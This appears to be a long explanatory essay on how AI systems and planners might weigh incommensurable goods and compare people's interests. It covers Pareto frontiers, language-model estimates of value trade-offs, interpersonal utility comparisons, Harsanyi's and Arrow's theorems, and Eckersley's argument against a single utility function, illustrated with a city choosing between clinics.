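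This example is not enough to support Goodman's argument, because two definitions can conflict without being on a par. One might be better for hiring. A formula can also misrepresent how two options compare without leading to a bad decision. If the clinics are on a par, a formula that scores them 275,000 and 200,000 misdescribes them, but the city does nothing wrong by building the one with the higher score.

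A stronger version of the worry is about who picks the numbers. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) extends Chang's idea from one person's choice to a system that affects many groups. Patients, residents and taxpayers may hold different but defensible views on how to weigh a shorter journey against a nearby doctor. A designer who writes one exchange rate into the objective takes a side in a political disagreement that a more precise formula will not settle.

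### Objections to incomparability

The most common objection is that people make these choices all the time. The city will build one of the clinics, and its decision implies a minimum or maximum price even if no one writes it down. A government that rejects the $50 million rule has in effect decided not to pay $12.5 million to prevent a death.

That is a good reason to make prices explicit when the goods are of the same kind. If the government rejects this rule but spends $50 million on another that prevents only two deaths, it could save two more lives by spending the money on this rule instead, whatever a life is worth. The reason is weaker when the goods differ. Choosing sorbet over pie shows only which dessert someone chose, since the same person might have had just as good a reason to choose pie.

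A second doubt is that ignorance may look like incomparability. Perhaps one clinic is better and the city doesn't know which. Chang uses desserts to answer this doubt, because someone who has tasted both knows everything relevant and may still find neither tastier, even after someone adds whipped cream to the pie. But a taster may fail to notice a small difference, so the first step of the argument could be false without anyone being able to tell.

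For public decisions, it is even harder to rule out ignorance as the reason a choice is hard. The general clinic had a 70 per cent chance of hiring its doctors, and news that all of them had signed contracts would settle the matter for many people. A useful test is whether the choice would still be hard if everyone knew exactly what would happen under each option. If so, more data will not help, though the difficulty might still lie in people's uncertainty about what matters. Dobbe and colleagues observe that designers who blame ignorance try to learn people's preferences more accurately, while those who think no common scale exists are more willing to reject a system altogether.

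Finally, gaps in preferences may lead to losses. Suppose the city plans the general clinic with the extra half-hour. It switches to the kidney clinic, which is on a par with it. Later it switches to the general clinic without the extra half-hour, which is also on a par with the kidney clinic. Each switch looked acceptable, but the city has ended up with a worse version of its original plan.

As a defence, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose never accepting an option worse than one already turned down. This rule blocks the second switch, but it requires the city to remember what it gave up. Two cities with the same values and the same kidney clinic plans could be free to do different things, only because one of them once had a better offer. That is odd but not obviously irrational, and a computer can easily keep the record. A machine therefore does not have to rank everything to avoid losses.

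### Choosing without a full ranking

A machine can still do useful work when it has no exchange rate. It can discard every option that another option beats, meaning that the other is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. What remains is called the Pareto frontier. Suppose the city had five proposals, each costing £1 million a year:

| Proposal | Residents with a doctor nearby | Dialysis patients spared the journey |
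|---|---|---|
| General clinic | 5,100 | 0 |
| Kidney clinic | 0 | 200 |
| Shared clinic | 2,500 | 110 |
| General clinic with a small dialysis room | 4,000 | 20 |
| Travelling clinic | 2,000 | 90 |

The shared clinic does better than the travelling clinic on both measures, so the AI system can rule out the travelling clinic without deciding how much one measure matters relative to the other. It should report the other four options.

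It can also show which prices would favour which proposal. If sparing a dialysis patient the journey is worth £6,000, the kidney clinic has the highest total when a nearby doctor is worth less than £216 per resident, the shared clinic when it is worth between £216 and about £254, and the general clinic when it is worth more. The councillors would want to know that the analysts' figure of £250 is only about £4 below the point where the general clinic overtakes the shared one.

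The clinic with the small dialysis room doesn't have the highest total under any fixed pair of weights. It still belongs in the report, because fixed weights make the twentieth dialysis patient count exactly as much as the two-hundredth. Someone who cares most about the 20 frailest patients might reasonably choose it.

This method may discard almost nothing when there are ten measures instead of two, because most proposals will be best at something. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) adds that the list only postpones the problem. A system that has to act must pick one option, which it can do only with a hidden weighting, an arbitrary rule or a human decision each time.

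Spizzirri is right that something has to break the tie. But if two options are on a par, an arbitrary rule does no harm in a single case, and a weighting can be stated openly. Postponing the choice also lets people see what they would be giving up. Milford similarly recommends that the EPA report the number of deaths a rule would prevent alongside any dollar value. A reader who rejects the figure of $12 million per death could then still use the analysis.

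### Language models as a source of prices

Surveys and wage studies are slow, and they leave many goods without a price. Language models are trained on large amounts of what people write about their lives, so they might be able to supply the missing figures. Research results are encouraging for averages but poor for single answers.

Abdel Haq and colleagues showed Americans pairs of completed life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers started from 28 stories and varied details at random. The main character died between the ages of 60 and 90, and household income ranged from a third below to a third above the usual level for the job. Some stories mentioned hardship at work or good health. The final data contained 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population.

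The researchers then gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. They had not yet published the human results, so the model could not have copied them. In one version it answered immediately, and in another it reasoned first.

Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. The correlation between the model and a person was 0.33 when the model answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first. The model therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, partly because it was less erratic. After allowing for random answers, the researchers estimated that the model picked the majority's preferred life in 86 per cent of pairs without reasoning and 92 per cent with it.

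Predicting choices is easier than getting prices right. The researchers calculated each price by dividing the effect of a year of life or a hardship on choices by the effect of income. The published results imply that when the model answered immediately, its value for longer life was about 45 per cent above the human one and its value for avoiding hardship was about 31 per cent below. The uncertainty was wide enough that the model's true values could equal the human ones. When the model reasoned first, its value for longer life was about 127 per cent above the human one, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

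Reasoning improved the model's predictions but made its prices less accurate. The researchers suggest that reasoning leads the model to focus on the most striking feature of a story, which is often enough to predict a choice but not to measure a trade-off. Even the smaller error could change a decision. If a model overstated a $10 million value of a statistical life by 45 per cent, it would give $14.5 million, and the $50 million rule would pass instead of failing.

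The study also doesn't show whether the two lives in a pair can be measured on one scale. Everyone had to pick one and couldn't answer that neither was better. When people saw the same pair again about four weeks later, they chose the same life only 74 per cent of the time. The researchers treat the changes as random error, but someone who finds two lives on a par might also choose differently on different days. A price calculated from these choices will look exact in either case.

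*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment, tested what models decide when a user asks about one situation. The researchers told six models, all now old, to act as a personal assistant and accept or refuse money on the user's behalf in return for a wait, a walk, a delayed meal or a painful electric shock. They varied the reward from €0.10 to €1,000, repeated each question five times, and defined the price as the reward that a model would accept half the time.

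The price of an hour's wait ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a shock at half the user's pain tolerance, the price was about €1 for Llama 3.3 and almost €150 for GPT-4o, while Mixtral rejected even €1,000. Small changes in the question also changed the prices. GPT-4o's price for the wait fell from €5.32 to €2.49 when the user asked in the first person. Llama's price was €0.96 in English, but it rejected €1,000 in Chinese. Some models rejected €1,000 for waiting no time at all, apparently because the offer looked suspicious.

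Cedro and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results don't show which price was closest to what users would want. But when prices differ this much, at most one can be right for the same person. A user who relied on one assistant would have no warning that another would have answered differently.

Newer models may explain some of the contrast between the two experiments, but the method probably matters too. Abdel Haq and colleagues got broadly similar results from GPT-4.1 and o3, which are also old, though smaller models did less well. Their prices came from thousands of varied stories, so quirks of wording could partly cancel out. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, for example, the order of the two stories affected its choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

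This suggests that the city could use a model to draft a price and then check it locally. A model could compare thousands of invented lives with and without a doctor nearby, and the analysts could see whether the result was close to £250. They could not assume that it applied to residents of the east. Telling GPT-5.4 a respondent's age, sex and family situation, and even their attitudes to money, work and risk, did not meaningfully improve its estimates, so the city would still have to ask some of those residents.

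## Comparing one person's gain with another person's loss

The city could use surveys to learn what each resident would give up for a nearby doctor, but not how a resident's benefit compares with a dialysis patient's. The analysts assumed that £1 of benefit matters equally whoever receives it, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. If £1 of benefit to a dialysis patient counted for 6.25 per cent more than £1 to a resident, the two clinics would tie.

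An interpersonal comparison is a judgment that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another person's loss. People make such judgments all the time. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. A machine that learns what people want from their choices has particular difficulty making these comparisons, because choices don't show how the strength of one person's preferences compares with another's.

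### Why choices leave the scale open

The traveller's utilities were 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. The numbers 10, 40 and 50 describe the traveller's preferences equally well, because Bangkok is still three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. In general, if a utility function u fits someone's choices between gambles, so does a + bu, where a is any number and b is any positive number. Changing a moves the zero, and changing b changes the size of the unit.

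This freedom does no harm when only one person is choosing. It matters as soon as someone adds up the utilities of several people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have these utilities for two options:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 90 | 0 | 0 | **90** |
| Option B | 0 | 30 | 30 | **60** |
| Option A, each scale stretched to run from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| Option B, each scale stretched to run from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **2** |

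A leads by 90 to 60 on the raw numbers, but B leads by 2 to 1 after rescaling, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Ana still wants A, Ben and Chloe still want B, and all three would accept the same gambles as before.

Which option has the higher total depends on the units used for each person, not on where each person's zero is set. Adding 500 to Ben's numbers would add 500 to both totals and leave the difference between them unchanged. But let k be the number of Ana's units that one of Ben's or Chloe's units is worth. Option A then totals 90 and option B totals 60k, so B has the higher total if k is above 1.5. We can't work out k from any choice that Ana, Ben or Chloe makes.

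*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) describes the same problem for AI systems that learn people's goals by watching what they do. Even perfect observation can't determine the scale of the numbers that represent each person's goals. Doubling one person's numbers doesn't change what is best for that person, but it may change what the system does for the group.

Harsanyi adds that comparing people's gains is different from comparing how well off they are. Adding up utilities requires comparing gains, so everyone's utility must be measured in a common unit. Giving priority to the worst-off requires identifying them, so the scales must also have a common zero.

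### Proposed common units

Gains and losses are usually compared in money. If Ana would pay £900 to get option A, and Ben and Chloe would pay £300 each to get option B, then A wins by £900 to £600. But Ana may be willing to pay more only because she has more to spend.

Analysts can correct for this with distributional weights, which make a pound count for less as the recipient's income rises. A common formula divides a reference income by the person's income and raises the result to a power e, which represents how quickly extra money loses importance as people get richer. Suppose Ana earns £60,000, Ben and Chloe earn £30,000 each, and the reference income is £30,000. If e is 0.5, each of Ana's pounds counts as 71p and A still has the higher weighted total, at £636 to £600. If e is 1, each counts as 50p and B has the higher total, at £600 to £450.

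The Biden administration added income-based weights to Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on cost-benefit analysis. The weights gave more value to effects on households below the national median income and less to effects on those above it. The Trump administration soon revoked the guidance. The economist Kip Viscusi, who reviewed a draft for the government, argues in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (2025) that the weights were a mistake. He accepts that an extra dollar generally matters less to a person as that person gets richer. But he says the evidence for comparisons between people is much weaker, because studies estimate each person's utility on a scale with an arbitrary zero point and unit.

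Viscusi also argues that agencies already favour poorer people by using the same value of a statistical life for everyone. If willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, the average figure is 1.9 times what a worker at the 10th percentile of income would pay. He would drop the weights and have agencies report the effects on each income group.

Such reports would be useful whatever one thinks of the weights. But leaving out the weights still involves a comparison, because it gives every dollar a weight of 1. Studies that can't show that a dollar matters less to Ana than to Ben also can't show that it matters equally to both.

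Rescaling each person's preferences to run from 0 to 1 removes the advantage of the rich, but it assumes that the gap between the best and worst option matters equally to everyone. That is hard to believe if Ana needs dialysis and Ben wants a shorter walk to the doctor. With only two options, the method amounts to a majority vote, because everyone with a preference adds 1 to one side.

With more than two options, strength of preference affects the result, but so does the choice of which options to include. Suppose someone proposes option C, which leaves Ana at 0 and puts Ben and Chloe at −60. Ben's and Chloe's scales now run from −60 to 30, so option A, which they value at 0, rises to 0.67 for each of them. The new totals are 2.33 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, so adding an option that nobody wanted has made A the winner.

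Researchers still use conventions like this because they need some scale. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues asked each participant to choose between two possible results of the US heart transplant system, about 40 times. They used the answers to work out how much weight each person gave to goals such as survival after transplant, deaths on the waiting list and equity. They then rescaled each person's weights to a standard size, averaged them and searched for the best allocation policy. Judged by the averaged weights, the new policy achieved 95 per cent of what perfect hindsight would allow, compared with 66 per cent for the current rules.

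These people were judging what the system should achieve, not seeking hearts for themselves, so giving them an equal say is easier to defend. Even so, Zilberstein and colleagues describe two conventions for "standard size", one in which the weights sum to 1 and one in which their squares do. The two are equivalent for a single person but can produce different averages across people. Suppose one person cares only about survival and another cares equally about survival and equity. If the weights sum to 1, survival gets 3 times the average weight of equity. If the squares sum to 1, it gets only about 2.4 times, because the person with two goals now has weights of 0.71 each instead of 0.5.

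Harsanyi wanted a better basis than convention for comparing people's gains and losses. In work including *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's tastes and circumstances. An observer who maximises expected utility will pick the option with the highest average utility. On the raw numbers, option A averages 90 ÷ 3 = 30 and option B averages 60 ÷ 3 = 20, so the observer would pick A.

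The equal chances prevent favouritism, but they don't determine k, so the observer still has to judge whether Ana's gain from A is three times Ben's gain from B. Harsanyi argues that differences in people's tastes have causes, such as their genes, education and experience. If the same psychological laws apply to everyone, a single function V could take a person's resources and psychological characteristics and return that person's utility, on the same scale for all. Harsanyi admits that we know very little about V and will sometimes be seriously wrong, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but he insists that a comparison can be mistaken and still be meaningful.

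Harsanyi's observer compares lives by empathy, a method that *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* criticises. One difficulty is that if the observer takes on all of Ana's tastes when imagining Ana's life, and all of Ben's when imagining Ben's, it is unclear whose tastes should rank the two lives. Harsanyi rejected another objection, from Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls, that utilities based on gambles show only people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance.

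Another proposal, which goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, uses the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as the unit. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends it with the premise that a change is an improvement if half the population notices a gain and the other half notices no loss. He shows that every noticeable step must then count equally, no matter who experiences it. Oddly, this means that if Ana can distinguish twice as many steps between misery and bliss as Ben can, the whole range of her experience counts twice as much as his.

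### When preferences are a poor guide

Most of these units depend on what people want, which may not be what is good for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences are often incomplete and change with time and context. Adding up reported preferences may therefore fail to measure people's welfare, even if the units are right.

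In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) describes a 1944 survey in Bengal, just after a famine, in which widows hardly ever reported being in "indifferent health" while widowers often complained of it. People in the Indian states with the worst schools and health care also tend to report the least illness. Sen's explanation is that people who are deprived for long enough adjust their hopes to what seems possible. An AI system that sent doctors where people asked for them most would neglect many of the people in greatest need.

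Sen would compare capabilities instead, meaning what people are able to do and be. He mentions someone whose income is well above the poverty line but who needs expensive kidney dialysis. A capability measure can include this person's hardship, which an income measure misses. Health economists do something similar when they count a quality-adjusted life year as equally valuable for everyone.

Measures of this kind are less distorted when people have lowered their hopes, but somebody has to choose which capabilities count and how much weight each gets. The measures can also conflict with people's own informed judgment about their lives. A dialysis patient might prefer the long journey because the nurses at the distant hospital are old friends, yet a move to the nearer clinic would count as a gain on an index of travel time.

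Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by an AI system negotiate the standards for its particular role. For the clinics, patients and residents would agree on what counts as a benefit before the analysts assigned any values. That would give the comparison some authority, if they could agree.

### Robbins's objection and Sen's reply

The British economist Lionel Robbins believed that no choice of unit could make these comparisons scientific. He wrote in 1938, in a passage Sen quotes, that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". On this view, nobody can observe that Ana's gain is larger than Ben's. Someone who says it is larger is making a value judgment, in effect about how much Ana's gain should count.

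Robbins called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender" in a note from the same year, reprinted as Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Other economists thought the implications were greater, and from the 1940s many of them restricted themselves to the Pareto criterion, by which a change is an improvement only if someone gains and nobody loses. The criterion can't rank options A and B, or any two options when each is better for someone.

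In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970), Sen objected that economists had considered only two extremes, full comparability and none at all. Many everyday judgments need something in between. For example, we can be confident that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost in total, without knowing how to convert each Roman's suffering into units of Nero's pleasure.

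In the same way, we can take a range of values for k that seem reasonable for Ana, Ben and Chloe, and accept a conclusion only if it holds for all of them. If k lies between 0.8 and 1.3, option A is better for every value in the range. If k lies between 1 and 2, we can't say which option is better. We are more likely to reach an answer when many people are affected. If twenty people each gained 30 from option B, its total would be 600k, and it would be the better option for any k above 0.15.

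Robbins could reply that the verdict on Nero is also a value judgment, but one that almost everyone shares. Sen answers with the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that people could hardly understand other minds without comparing them with their own. In an even simpler case from Ng, most people would agree that your preference for an ant bite over a pool of boiling water is at least a hundred times stronger than my preference for avoiding an ant bite. That sounds like a claim about how much boiling water hurts, and it would be strange to call it only an expression of values.

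These examples make it hard to believe that all comparisons are arbitrary, but they don't show that anyone can make precise ones. The choice between the clinics changes if the analysts are wrong by 6.25 per cent about how a dialysis patient's benefit compares with a resident's, and nobody can judge that so precisely. Sen's method wouldn't rule out either clinic, and the councillors would learn that the £75,000 difference in the totals is no reason to prefer one.

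### A test for a common unit

Robbins's challenge was to find something outside people's minds that could serve as a shared measure. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) use only people's rankings of outcomes to work out what properties such a measure would need.

They start with money in an especially simple case. Suppose an extra £t always raises a person's utility by exactly t, whatever else the person has. If this is true of everyone, then everyone's utility is in pounds. Caradonna and Raines extend the idea from adding pounds to any rule, written φₜ, that changes one state of the world into another and behaves like adding an amount t. Adding nothing must change nothing, and adding 2 and then 3 must be the same as adding 5. One such rule increases everything in a household's shopping basket by the same percentage. The rule is a unit for a utility function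 u if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state x and every amount t that is possible there. Several people's utilities are comparable if one rule satisfies this equation for all of them.

A common unit has to be something everyone wants more of, so one doesn't always exist. If the only possibilities are A, B and gambles between them, Ana, Ben and Chloe have no common unit, because making A more likely pleases Ana and displeases the other two.

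The main result for planners says what to do when a common unit does exist. It assumes a planner who meets four conditions:

- The planner uses only the comparisons of gains and losses that the unit supports.
- The ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two.
- An option that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher.
- It makes no difference which person has which utility.

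Caradonna and Raines prove that this planner must choose the option with the largest sum of utilities. Economists already had a similar theorem, but it assumed that utilities are comparable. The new version defines when a planner is justified in treating them as comparable.

However, a group may have several valid units. For gambles over money prizes, one is a shift of a fixed amount of probability from the worst prize to the best. This unit gives everyone a scale of the same length, so rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 is legitimate here. Another unit is a change that multiplies the chance of every prize except the worst by the same factor. This unit turns the utilities into logarithms, and adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the original numbers.

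The two units can rank the same options differently. Suppose one option gives two people utilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.5 each. The sum is higher for the unequal option (1.1 against 1.0), but the product is higher for the equal one (0.25 against 0.18). Caradonna and Raines say that a planner needs further economic or ethical reasons to pick a unit, and they don't claim that any unit measures what people feel. The planner therefore still has to make the value judgment that Robbins pointed to, although it now has far fewer possible answers.

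Their theory also casts doubt on a common way of adding up households' welfare in money. Economists often measure a household's welfare by the income it would need, at fixed reference prices, to live as well as it does now. In the paper's example, three households spend 20, 50 and 80 per cent of their income on the first of two goods. The third household has twice the income of each of the others. A government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good.

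| Total loss to households | Tax on first good | Tax on second good |
|---|---|---|
| In a common unit | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| In the money measure | 1.55 | 1.31 |

The common unit here is an equal percentage increase in everything a household buys, so a 1 per cent loss counts the same for rich and poor. On that basis, the government should tax the first good, which the richest household buys most. If losses are measured in money instead, that household's losses count for more, and the government should tax the second good.

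Caradonna and Raines call the money total "incoherent" because its three parts have no common unit of any kind. Their proof starts with a basket containing one unit of each good. The effects of any small change to the basket on the three households' money measures, m₁, m₂ and m₃, satisfy 6m₁ − 9m₂ + 4m₃ = 0. Adding a little of a common unit would have to raise all three measures by the same amount t. But then 6t − 9t + 4t = 0, so t is zero.

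Adding up gains and losses in money can be valid, as it was with pounds in the simple case at the start. But using the same reference prices for everyone is not enough to make the sum meaningful. An analyst, or an AI system doing the same job, also has to check that the people concerned have preferences that make money a common unit.

### What better data could settle

Some disagreements about comparisons are disagreements about facts. Better data could show how much sleep and work dialysis patients lose because of the journey, or how many residents have stopped seeking care because the doctor is too far away. With enough detail about people's preferences, a machine could test whether those preferences have a common unit. And if Harsanyi is right that everyone's tastes follow the same psychological laws, research could improve our estimate of V and narrow the range of reasonable values for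 k.

Even a model that predicted every choice Ana, Ben and Chloe will ever make could not show whether k is 1 or 2, because their choices would fit both values equally well. Brain scans or questionnaires might help, but only if the same reading or answer means the same feeling in different people. That assumption is reasonable for the pain of a burn, but less so for Harsanyi's own hard case, a group of people who claim to greatly enjoy abstract art that does not move anyone else.

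Different measures can also conflict in ways that more data won't resolve. Viscusi points out that people report the least happiness in middle age, which is also when they will pay the most to reduce their risk of death. Larger surveys could measure both patterns more precisely, but a planner comparing a 45-year-old with a 75-year-old still wouldn't know which one to use.

Even a perfect measure of enjoyment would not settle the moral question of how to divide income between people. Sen considers a person whose disability makes it harder to get enjoyment from income. A planner who maximised total enjoyment would give this person less money than other people, but someone could object that the person should get more.

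## Combining many people's interests into one decision

Suppose a planner had a common unit, so that one point of utility meant the same for everyone. The planner would still need an aggregation rule, which turns many people's utilities or rankings into one decision. Reasonable rules can pick different options from the same numbers, even with only two people:

| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product | Lower of the two |
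|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 4 | 10 | **24** | 4 |
| Z | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 20.25 | **4.5** |

Adding picks X, multiplying picks Y, and protecting the worst-off picks Z. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) points out that all three rules belong to one family. A standard formula for the family sums u^(1−α) ÷ (1−α) over everyone, where α measures how much the planner dislikes inequality. When α is 0, this is the ordinary sum. When α is 1, the formula is replaced by the sum of the logarithms of u, which gives the same ranking as multiplying. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off person matters. For these options, X ranks first if α is below about 0.23, Z ranks first if it is above about 5.7, and Y ranks first in between. The planner can choose without an exact figure for α, but any choice among the three implies a range for it.

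The product appeals to people who doubt that a common unit exists, because doubling all of Ana's numbers doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. However, moving a person's zero can change the ranking. If we add 5 to each of Ben's numbers, the products become 60, 54 and 42.75, and X wins. The usual zero is what each person would have without an agreement, which helps people who lose little by walking away. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) warns that rules based on bargaining power come close to "might makes right".

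### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's impartial observer was one argument for adding up utilities. In 1955 he also proved a theorem that doesn't need the observer. It has three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences over gambles meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so an expected utility represents them.
- The planner's preferences meet the same conditions.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the planner.

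It follows that the planner ranks prospects by a weighted sum, W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, possibly plus a constant. If the planner must also prefer any prospect that is better for someone and worse for nobody, every weight can be positive.

Multiplying people's utilities can conflict with what they all prefer or with the independence condition, as a coin toss shows. In this example, heads gives Ana 9 and Ben 1, tails gives Ana 1 and Ben 9, and a safe option gives them 4 each. A planner who multiplies the final utilities gets 9 from the toss either way and 16 from the safe option, so the planner chooses the safe option. But Ana and Ben each expect 5 from the toss, so both prefer it. If the planner multiplies their expected utilities instead, the toss is worth 25. A toss between two outcomes worth 9 is then worth more than either outcome, which breaks the independence condition.

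The theorem supports adding, but as Shulman and Bostrom note, it does not determine the weights. Any of the three options could therefore still win. If Ana's weight is 1, X wins when Ben's weight is below 1.33, Y wins when it is between 1.33 and 3, and Z wins when it is above 3. Treating everyone equally still requires the common unit.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that independence is too strict for a planner. If Ana and Ben both need the only available kidney, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to Ana. But under Harsanyi's assumptions, a planner who thinks the two outcomes are equally good must think the toss is no better than choosing Ana. Defenders can reply that "Ana got the kidney after a fair toss" and "Ana got the kidney because someone picked her" are different outcomes. This makes preferring the toss consistent with the theorem, but describing outcomes finely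 enough can make almost any behaviour fit a utility function.

### Inequality, rights and the utility monster

The sum doesn't depend on how benefits are distributed, so X can win while leaving Ben with 1. Utilitarians, who hold that the right choice is the one with the largest total well-being, reply that utility is not money. If utility is the square root of money, giving £100 to one person produces 10, while splitting it evenly between two people produces about 7.07 each, or 14.1 in total. Adding up utilities therefore tends to favour equal incomes. Someone who objects to X may be reading 10 and 1 as amounts of money, and so correcting for inequality twice. The reply is weaker when some people get less well-being than others from the same amount of money, as in Sen's example of a person with a disability.

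Moore and colleagues tested which rule people find more intuitive. They asked American participants to advise a health department on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size, and to pick the "best compromise". In one scenario, one proposal cut the average cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others. Another cut it by $51 for all three groups. The savings from the first proposal have the larger sum ($203 against $153), while those from the second have the larger product.

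When the product rule and the sum rule favored different options, people who saw only the numbers chose the product rule's option in 116 of 216 answers. People who also saw charts chose it in 145 to 165. People chose the sum rule's option in 24 to 38 answers, compared with the 72 expected from random guessing. One chart showed each proposal as an area, which made the option with the largest sum look biggest, but most people who saw it still chose the product rule's option. People also chose the product rule's option more often than the one favored by the rule that protects the worst-off.

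This is weaker evidence against utilitarianism than it looks. Asking for the "best compromise" encourages people to look for something every group could accept. The participants also saw dollars, days, minutes and years of life, not utilities. As Moore and colleagues acknowledge, multiplying amounts gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. A participant who thinks the hundredth dollar matters less than the first could therefore add up utilities and still choose the option with the highest product every time. The experiment does count against adding up raw dollars or days, as simple cost-benefit analyses do. But the rules usually give the same answer. They disagreed in 17 per cent of scenarios with random outcomes, and in only 1,521 of 98,694 cases (about 1.5 per cent) from a large collection of moral dilemmas.

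Maximizing total utility can also require violating someone's rights. Five patients who need organs might together gain more than one healthy visitor would lose, so a hospital that maximized the total would take the visitor's organs. Utilitarians usually answer that people would stop going to hospitals that did this, so a strict rule against it produces more well-being in the long run. They are probably right, but their answer makes the visitor's safety depend on a forecast. A planner can instead rule out options that violate rights and add up utilities only for the rest. This is easy to program once someone has written down the rights, but it means that utilities alone no longer determine the ranking.

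The philosopher Robert Nozick extended the objection in 1974 with the utility monster, a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Maximising the sum would mean giving it everything. Derek Parfit replied that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human lives, which is some reason to distrust our reactions to the case. But he thought that a very large population, which is not hard to imagine, could produce similar results.

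How much the monster takes depends on the rule. Suppose that utility is proportional to resources, and that a monster gets 1,000 times as much from each unit as Ana does. Ana's share of the resources would be:

| Rule | Against one monster | Against 1,000 monsters |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0% | 0% |
| Product | 50% | 0.1% |
| Protect the worst-off | 99.9% | 50% |

Multiplying stops a single monster from taking everything, but it does little to protect Ana against a crowd of them. Protecting the worst-off is better for her in both cases, but it can be very wasteful, since a single monster gets only 0.1 per cent of the resources even though it could use them far better.

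### Voting in circles

If nobody can find a common unit, the planner may have only rankings to work with. Suppose three councillors rank three of the city's proposals:

- Councillor 1: general clinic, kidney clinic, shared clinic.
- Councillor 2: kidney clinic, shared clinic, general clinic.
- Councillor 3: shared clinic, general clinic, kidney clinic.

The general clinic beats the kidney clinic by two votes to one, the kidney clinic beats the shared clinic by two to one, and the shared clinic beats the general clinic by two to one. Each councillor has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences are circular. If the council votes on two proposals and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

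Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that a cleverer voting system can't fully fix this. With three or more options and at least two voters, no rule based only on rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any rankings the voters might have.
- It always produces a complete ranking without circles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
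- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails the second condition. A planner who adds up people's utilities in a common unit avoids Arrow's theorem, because such utilities carry more information than rankings. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) suggests for a similar reason that Arrow's constraints may not apply to AI systems. This is optimistic for a system that learns only from people's choices, because choices don't reveal how to measure different people's utilities in a common unit.

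### Eckersley's case against a single utility function

Eckersley, a computer scientist, was more worried by impossibility theorems in population ethics, which studies choices that affect how many people exist and how good their lives are. Here comparable utilities don't remove the problem. The simplest theorem he describes comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. These four populations illustrate it, with welfare above zero meaning that a life is worth living:

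| Population | People | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 million | 100 |
| Q | the same million, plus 1 billion others | 101 for the million, 1 for the others |
| R | 1.001 billion | 2 |
| S | 1.001 billion | 3 |

Four plausible judgments about them can't all be true:

1. Q is at least as good as P, because the original million are better off and the extra lives are worth living.
2. R is at least as good as Q, because it is perfectly equal and most people in it are better off.
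3. S is better than R, because everyone is better off.
4. P is at least as good as S, because no number of barely worthwhile lives is better than a population of excellent ones.

The first three judgments imply that S is better than P, which contradicts the fourth. Changing the numbers doesn't remove the contradiction, because the argument works with however many extra people the second judgment requires. A planner who maximises total welfare rejects the fourth judgment, and one who maximises average welfare rejects the first.

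Since a utility function can't contain a circle, it must violate at least one of the four. Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about lives should not have a single utility function. He would let such a system leave some comparisons open, or attach probabilities to them. He proves that at least two comparisons in any such circle must stay open. If the system declines only to compare P with S, the first three judgments still commit it to preferring S.

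This is a good argument about systems that could shape the size of future populations, because people disagree deeply about which judgment to give up. It is much less persuasive about the clinics, because the circle depends on adding people, and the city is choosing between services for existing residents. Eckersley answers that even small systems face these tensions, since one that allocates doctors' time affects how long people live and whether they have children. That is true, but such effects are a minor part of most medical decisions. He also claims more broadly that similar conflicts arise between any competing goals, such as freedom and welfare. Weighing such goals does require exchange rates that people dispute, but that disagreement doesn't amount to a contradiction.

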